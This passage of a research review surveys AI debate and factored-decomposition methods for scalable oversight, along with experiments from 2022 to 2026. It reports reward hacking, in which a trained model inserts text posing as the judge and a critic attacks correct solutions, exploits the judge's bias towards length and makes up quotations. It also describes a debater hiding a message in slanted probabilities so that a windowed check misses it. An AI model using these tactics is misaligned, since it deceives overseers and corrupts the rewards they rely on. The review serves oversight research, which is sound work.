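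Finally, the honest side has to find a stable argument whose parts it can answer. This may be easy for a question that many independent studies address. A mathematical proof is the standard hard case, since every step has to be right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests having a computer check mathematical subclaims and using debate for the rest, in the hope that most questions are of one kind or the other. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This helps when judges are careless, but not when the argument itself has only one line of support, like the physics arguments of 2020. Nobody has shown how many important questions have stable arguments.

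### Right verdicts with slanted evidence

A debate that always ends in the right verdict can still influence the judge's opinions on other matters. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe and there are many ways to show it, but the debater picks evidence that hints at neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about. Every statement is accurate and the verdict is correct, but the judge may come away with an opinion about who is to blame. The question that Barnes and Christiano added to every round, about which answer was better, does not prevent this, because the better answer still wins.

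Holland and colleagues analyse this in doubly-efficient debate with probabilities, as in the caffeine example. Alice's reported probabilities need only be roughly right, because the judge has to allow for chance. She uses this freedom to send a message about a hidden fact, reporting every probability slightly too high, by an amount *Δ*, if the fact is true, and slightly too low if it is false. As long as *Δ* stays below a certain limit, her chance of winning against an honest Bob changes by little more than one percentage point.

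The judge learns almost nothing from a single step, just as one toss does not reveal whether a coin lands heads 50 or 51 per cent of the time. Many tosses would make the difference obvious. Holland and colleagues prove that the information in the transcript grows at least in proportion to *Δ*² × *T*, where *T* is the number of steps, until the transcript reveals a fixed share of what there is to know about the hidden fact. With *K* = 1, the limit on *Δ* is about 0.04 percentage points, so the message would take something like millions of steps to build up. Short debates of this kind are therefore fairly safe from this trick, but debaters using ordinary language have far more freedom than a rounding error allows.

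The theorem measures how much the transcript reveals, not how far it misleads. In the formal model, the signal matches the hidden fact, so a judge who decoded it would learn something true. Holland and colleagues mention that one could instead measure how close the judge's beliefs come to those the debater wants, but they prove nothing about this and report no experiment with judges. The bridge example plausibly describes how people react to selected evidence, but the mathematics does not establish it.

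As a partial remedy, they let Bob also object if Alice's probabilities have been too high or too low on average over the last *W* steps. An average over many steps is more precise than a single step, so the judge can detect smaller shifts, but has to check every step in the window. The window must cover at least 256 steps to catch the largest shift that the original rules let through. The check works only against a constant slant. Alice could report some probabilities too high and others too low, encoding the message in their order, and her average would still look honest.

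## 2022 to 2026: experiments with language models as experts and judges

The proofs about debate assume that the judge gets the easy questions right and that the honest side can do what the rules ask of it. Only experiments can show whether language models meet these assumptions. In 2019, Ought had people write the sub-questions, the experts' answers and the verdicts. It wanted machine-learning systems to do this one day, but thought that the systems of the time could not do open-ended reasoning. Its trials with GPT-2 had given only weak evidence that a model could split up questions, even with a lot of help. GPT-2 learned to split up numerical estimates only from examples in a rigid format, which gave a formal version of the question, the quantities to look up and the operation that combines them.

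In September 2022, Ought published the *Factored Cognition Primer*, a tutorial on writing programs that combine many calls to a language model, and a software library for building them. Each call can handle one small piece of a task, as each participant did in Ought's 2018 experiments. By the time the tutorial came out, other researchers had started testing debate on hidden texts.

### Debates about stories

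The first of these tests still used people as experts and judges. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used multiple-choice questions about texts of roughly 5,000 words, mostly science-fiction stories. Professional writers read the whole text and argued for one of two answers in at most 500 characters, and they could add up to three quotations. Writers on both sides earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, whereas in Ought's question game only the malicious expert was paid for success.

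The judges had 90 seconds with the story. They could click on a quotation to see it in context, which ruled out false quotations, but they could not ask questions. Each judge decided the whole question alone. Judges did best when they saw the quotations without the arguments, and worst when they saw neither. In a survey afterwards, a quarter of them said they mistrusted the arguments. The result was similar with Ought's earlier claim trees, where the quotations were informative but the subclaims added no clear benefit.

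One possible reason was that the two arguments did not respond to each other. So in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added counter-arguments, kept only the better half of their judges and gave them up to five minutes. The judges still could not ask questions. They chose the right answer 74.8 per cent of the time with the story and the quotations, 72.8 per cent when they also had the arguments, and 72.2 per cent after they had read the counter-arguments too. They abstained on some of the remaining questions.

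These differences are too small to show that arguments do harm. But judges who read arguments were more often confidently wrong when the reward for abstaining was low. This disadvantage disappeared when the researchers raised the reward. Judges who had read the counter-arguments then gave 4.9 right answers for every wrong one, the same as judges who had seen only quotations.

We can't learn much from either experiment about a judge who is far behind the experts, because five minutes with the story was often enough to find the answer, whereas Ought's judges could never read the whole text. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges could not read the story at all. Human debaters could show the judge quotations that the software had verified, and the judge could question them between rounds. One judge still handled the whole dispute. The experiment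 compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for an answer that may be right or wrong and the judge decides whether to believe it. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time with debate and 74 per cent with consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no such advantage.

### Better debaters, better verdicts

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that language models could debate well enough to help judges. Their paper, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of story, with language models as debaters and either people or weaker models as judges. The judges saw only the parts that the debaters quoted, and a program marked which quotations occurred in the text. Debate raised the model judges' accuracy from 48 per cent without any help to 76 per cent, and the human judges' accuracy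 from 60 to 88 per cent. Letting the judge ask questions between rounds made no clear difference, and no judge passed a question on to another judge.

Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. To make debaters more persuasive, the researchers had them produce several possible statements and choose among them with a model that, like the judge, had not read the story, so the selection rewarded only persuasion. Debaters won more often when they were defending the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the stronger debaters.

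Irving and colleagues claimed in 2018 that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and this seems to hold here. But the setting favours the honest debater, because a story usually contains a sentence that settles the question, and the debater can show it to the judge. Accuracy also depended on which model was the judge.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model on debates against copies of itself. The judge became more accurate when the debaters had been trained this way, but training single consultants brought no such improvement. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) puts the gain in judge accuracy at a modest 4 per cent or so.

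*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), by a team at Google DeepMind, extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, where a judge can see the whole problem but may not be able to solve it. In some of these debates the judge could ask questions, but again there was only one judge. With nothing hidden from the judge, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy than in the experiments with stories. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, debate brought no significant improvement over asking the weak judge for an answer directly.

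Part of the success with stories may therefore come from retrieval. Debaters find the right passage for a judge who can't read the story, and a search engine might do some of that too. Ought used hidden texts only as a stand-in for expert knowledge and hoped the method would later work for subjects like physics. But a physicist's advantage over a layperson is much more like the debaters' advantage in the situation where debate helped least.

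### Sub-questions in separate contexts

None of these debates divided the judging among several workers. Other experiments do divide the work, but they have no opposing experts and are closer to factored generation.

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, wanted to know whether a model's written reasoning shows how it really reached its answer. The usual way to obtain such reasoning is *chain of thought*, in which the model writes out its steps in one go. They compared this with a procedure that they call factored decomposition:

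1. The model splits the question into sub-questions, some of which may refer to the answers to others.
2. It answers each sub-question in a new context, without seeing the original question.
3. It revises the list of open sub-questions in the light of the answers, and repeats the previous step until it has enough information.
4. It answers the original question from the list of sub-questions and answers.

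The researchers then inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. With chain of thought, the model changed its final answer only 9.6 per cent of the time, which suggests that the answer often depended little on the written reasoning. With factored decomposition, it changed its answer 33.6 per cent of the time. They also added misleading cues to the question, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. This lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points with chain of thought and by 3.6 points with factored decomposition. A hint in the original question cannot affect a model that sees only a sub-question. For the same reason, Ought did not tell the judge of a sub-question which answer the verdict would help.

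Answering the sub-questions in separate contexts reduced accuracy. Averaged over 1,200 questions from four datasets, accuracy was 86.0 per cent with chain of thought and 81.8 per cent with factored decomposition. When the model split the question but answered all the parts in a single context, accuracy was 85.6 per cent, so most of the loss came from the separate contexts and not from the splitting. Workers with little context sometimes lack information they need. The experiment involved no deception, and nothing checked the answers to the sub-questions.

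Work from 2026 suggests that this way of answering questions is becoming less useful as models improve. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,433 multi-step factual questions, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The models could not look anything up. The researchers broke down each question themselves and checked every breakdown by hand. In one condition, the model answered each sub-question in a separate call that contained neither the original question nor the other steps.

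Smaller models improved a lot with this method. On one dataset, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 31.7 to 61.0 per cent. The best models improved little or not at all, and GPT-5.1 fell from 53.9 to 46.1 per cent on the hardest dataset. The researchers suspect that these models already do the necessary steps internally.

People had checked the breakdowns, so the remaining errors must come from how the model carried them out or from facts it does not know. A model that is wrong about when a country joined the European Union will still be wrong when asked that question in isolation. Ought's game deals with this problem through quotations, which give the judge at the bottom something to rely on besides an expert's memory.

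Breaking up questions did help detect errors. When a model's direct answer differed from the one it reached through sub-questions, the direct answer was often wrong, and this sign of error was most reliable for the best models. Madhwal and colleagues therefore had models answer "I don't know" whenever the two answers disagreed, which caught errors better than standard measures of model uncertainty. This result fits Ought's reason for preferring evaluation to generation, which is that breaking up a question may help more with checking an answer than with finding one. But both answers came from the same model, which had no incentive to make them agree, whereas a malicious expert would choose sub-answers that fit its false conclusion.

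### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*' experiments, nothing was hidden.

The judge saw a programming problem or logic puzzle and a stronger model's solution, and had to decide whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, the stronger model then argued for its solution. In debate, a critic also read the solution and agreed or disagreed with it. The critic could take either side, so neither party was assigned to deceive the judge. A single judge read everything and asked no questions.

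The researchers calculated an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, separately for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts, and averaged the two. They did not use plain accuracy because a useless judge can score well on it. If three quarters of the solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is right 75 per cent of the time but has an average F1 score of only 43 per cent.

| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) | Judge did its own checking: consultancy → debate |
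|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The gains in the last two rows are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gain in the first row falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself instead of repeating what the others had said.

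Elasky and colleagues explain the pattern with two conditions. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to treat the critic's statement as a claim to check. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when given the critic's statement. Because the conditions failed together and there were only five pairings, the experiment can't show how much each one matters.

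Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions, which is what matters most when the verdict is used as a reward. For example, the critic might give an input on which a program fails, and the judge could work through that one case. This is very close to what Ought calls a base case. Further rounds of rebuttal changed almost nothing.

The successful judges also ended up within three points of their critics' accuracy. That is a good result with a critic trying to be right, but the experiment does not show how well the same judges would resist a critic trying to mislead them.

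### Experts who can change their minds

Another proposal has the experts collaborate instead of opposing each other. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two models answer difficult academic questions independently and kept the 620 cases in which they disagreed and one of them was right. In their version of debate, each model had to defend its first answer. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the *crux*, the premise, step or sub-question on which the disagreement depended. After each turn, a model could keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker model judged the result after at most five turns.

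| Share of correct answers (%) | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Two independent arguments | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Better expert's first answer | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

The overall gain over debate is 12.9 percentage points. Debate is a weak baseline here, though, because choosing at random between the two experts' answers would be right half the time. Reading two independent arguments also helped the judge more than debate did.

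The experts came to an agreement in at least 96 per cent of cases, so the gain did not usually come from narrowing their dispute to a small question, the crux, that the judge could settle. The judge GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of the 607 answers on which the experts agreed, and had to choose between rival answers only 12 times. The judge therefore contributed very little, and the results depended on which expert persuaded the other. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, the discussion gave worse results than always taking Claude's first answer. With the other pair, it gave slightly better results than the stronger expert alone, which suggests that those two learned something from each other. Judges stronger than the two in the table did better with debate.

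Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts mostly follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that a fundamentally dishonest model would be a problem for both methods. In disagreement resolution, such a model could keep its position until the honest one changed its own. Ought's Most Interesting Branch also relied on experts to agree, but only on which part of the tree to explore. A judge still had to settle the dispute at the end of the path.

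### Training on the judge's verdict

The 2026 experiments described so far used models that had already been trained. Ought wanted the judge's choice to serve as a reward, but its game could not show whether experts who care only about that reward would become honest. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar question on mathematics problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model supplies the reward. Reward hacking means earning higher rewards by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

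A model called Alice wrote a solution. In the baseline, a weaker model judged the solution alone. In debate, a second copy of Alice's model, called Bob, wrote a critique before the weaker model judged. The researchers sampled eight verdicts from the judge for each exchange. If six favoured Alice, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The researchers used these rewards to train the model that played both Alice and Bob, but they did not change the judge. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

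Without a critic, Alice's rewards kept rising while her solutions eventually got worse. She learned to insert comments in which she posed as the judge or as Bob, and after 60 per cent of the training almost every solution contained them. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob present, the judge's verdicts kept agreeing with the correct answers for much longer, and Alice's accuracy did not collapse after its peak.

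Debate raised peak accuracy only from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. The more important benefit is probably that accuracy held up as training continued, because without the correct answers nobody can tell when to stop training before accuracy starts to fall.

#### How the critic behaved

The rewards made Alice more accurate but did not make Bob honest. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was right, but he rarely did later. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he earned points only when Alice lost them, so he learned to attack correct solutions too. Some of his objections pointed to real gaps, and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

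In preliminary experiments without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long texts. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. They also admit that a short limit can keep a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Ought's second experts had this problem when they could not fit a scattered flaw into 200 characters. The 650-character limit in Ought's game was meant to keep the judge from knowing the full text, but these later experiments suggest that limiting what experts can write may also protect the judge from exploitation.

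The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then routinely made up quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Ought's rule against false quotations would have blocked the made-up quotations, and a program could enforce the rule by comparing each quotation with the text.

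A rebuttal by Alice made the weakened judge more reliable but did not help the normal judge. This may explain why Elasky and colleagues found rebuttals unnecessary, since a judge who can check a critique without help does not need the reply. Ought's judges, who could not read the text, were more like the weakened judge.

Two further tests concern honesty more directly. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, training led her back to solving the problems correctly, apparently because that was the easier way to win. When they told Bob to mislead the weakened judge, he kept inventing errors despite the training.

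They also trained Bob with the correct answers available. Bob quickly became good at telling right solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. Ought's argument for its game requires an honest expert who can both find the right answer and defend it, and these results suggest that defending it may be harder.

Another training experiment, by Wells and colleagues in 2026, was less encouraging. Kenton and colleagues report that solutions became more accurate but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. They note that the model could already solve most of the problems before training, and think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting the length of its reasoning. Both experiments used mathematics, where the judge can in principle work out the answer alone. It is still unknown whether debate helps in the same way with questions of judgement,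 which are the ones Ought cared about.

### A judge who can check a few facts

A judge in Ought's game may ask up to six questions. An informal experiment in 2026 found that reliable answers to a judge's questions do not always help. Two copies of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters debated questions about three invented worlds, each described in about a page. The debaters could read the description. The judge could not, but it could ask another model whether the text supported a particular claim, and that model answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

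The table shows how often the dishonest debater won, in 318 debates on 106 questions:

| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| 8 billion parameters | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

For the larger judge, two checks raised the number of wrong verdicts from 6 to 30. With 20 checks it made no mistakes, but that test covered only 39 debates.

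The larger judge's new mistakes came mostly from misleading answers to its questions. In one case, it asked whether the text stated that somebody had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text stated that the penalty had been paid but didn't mention whether there was a dispute. The checking model answered "no" instead of "not addressed", and the judge lost confidence in an honest debater who had been essentially right.

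The smaller judge more often checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater. When the check confirmed the claim, the judge took this as evidence that the whole argument was sound. Claim validation, one of the questioning strategies from 2019, has the same weakness.

These failures in asking questions and interpreting the answers count against the second premise of Ought's argument, that a judge with correct answers to the sub-questions will reach the right verdict. The checking model's mistakes also count against the first premise, because it sometimes got what should have been a base case wrong. The experiment was small, and better instructions for the checking model might have removed many of the errors. It also didn't test Ought's rules, because the judge questioned a supposedly neutral model instead of two experts with opposite aims.

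### The recursive game remains untested

A limited search of research papers published since 2024 found no experiment in which language models play Ought's full game, with a fresh judge for every sub-question. Li and colleagues study debates that work through a tree of claims level by level, but they prove theorems rather than run experiments.

None of the following experiments combines all the ingredients of the game:

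| Experiment | Is the evidence hidden from the judge? | Does an expert have to defend a wrong answer? | Can the judge ask questions? | Does a separate worker handle each sub-question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, both studies | Partly, through a time limit | Yes | No | No |
| Khan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | In some debates | No |
| Radhakrishnan and colleagues | No judge | No | No judge | Yes |
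| Madhwal and colleagues | No judge | No | No judge | Yes, in one condition |
| Elasky and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | No | In debate only | No | No |
| Kenton and colleagues | No | No, but the critic gains whenever the solution loses | No | No |

No experiment has combined opposing experts with separate workers, because those with opposing experts use a single judge who reads the whole dispute. Nobody has therefore measured how often a model picks the honest answer to a sub-question without knowing the question above it, or how errors in sub-questions affect the answers above them. Debate training ensembles eight verdicts per exchange, but they all come from the same model. Combining them can reduce random errors, but it did not remove the bias towards long critiques, which all eight shared.

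Language models now make it practical to test the game. A full tree of depth 2, in which every judge above the bottom level asks six questions, needs 43 judges and 86 answers from the experts. That would have taken Ought's participants weeks, but debate training already uses language models for far more judgements. A useful test would run the same questions at depths 0, 1 and 2, with the same limit on what each judge may read, and would train the malicious expert to win. It would also need to record how many trees finish, because a language model that is unsure can keep asking questions, as Ought's participants did.
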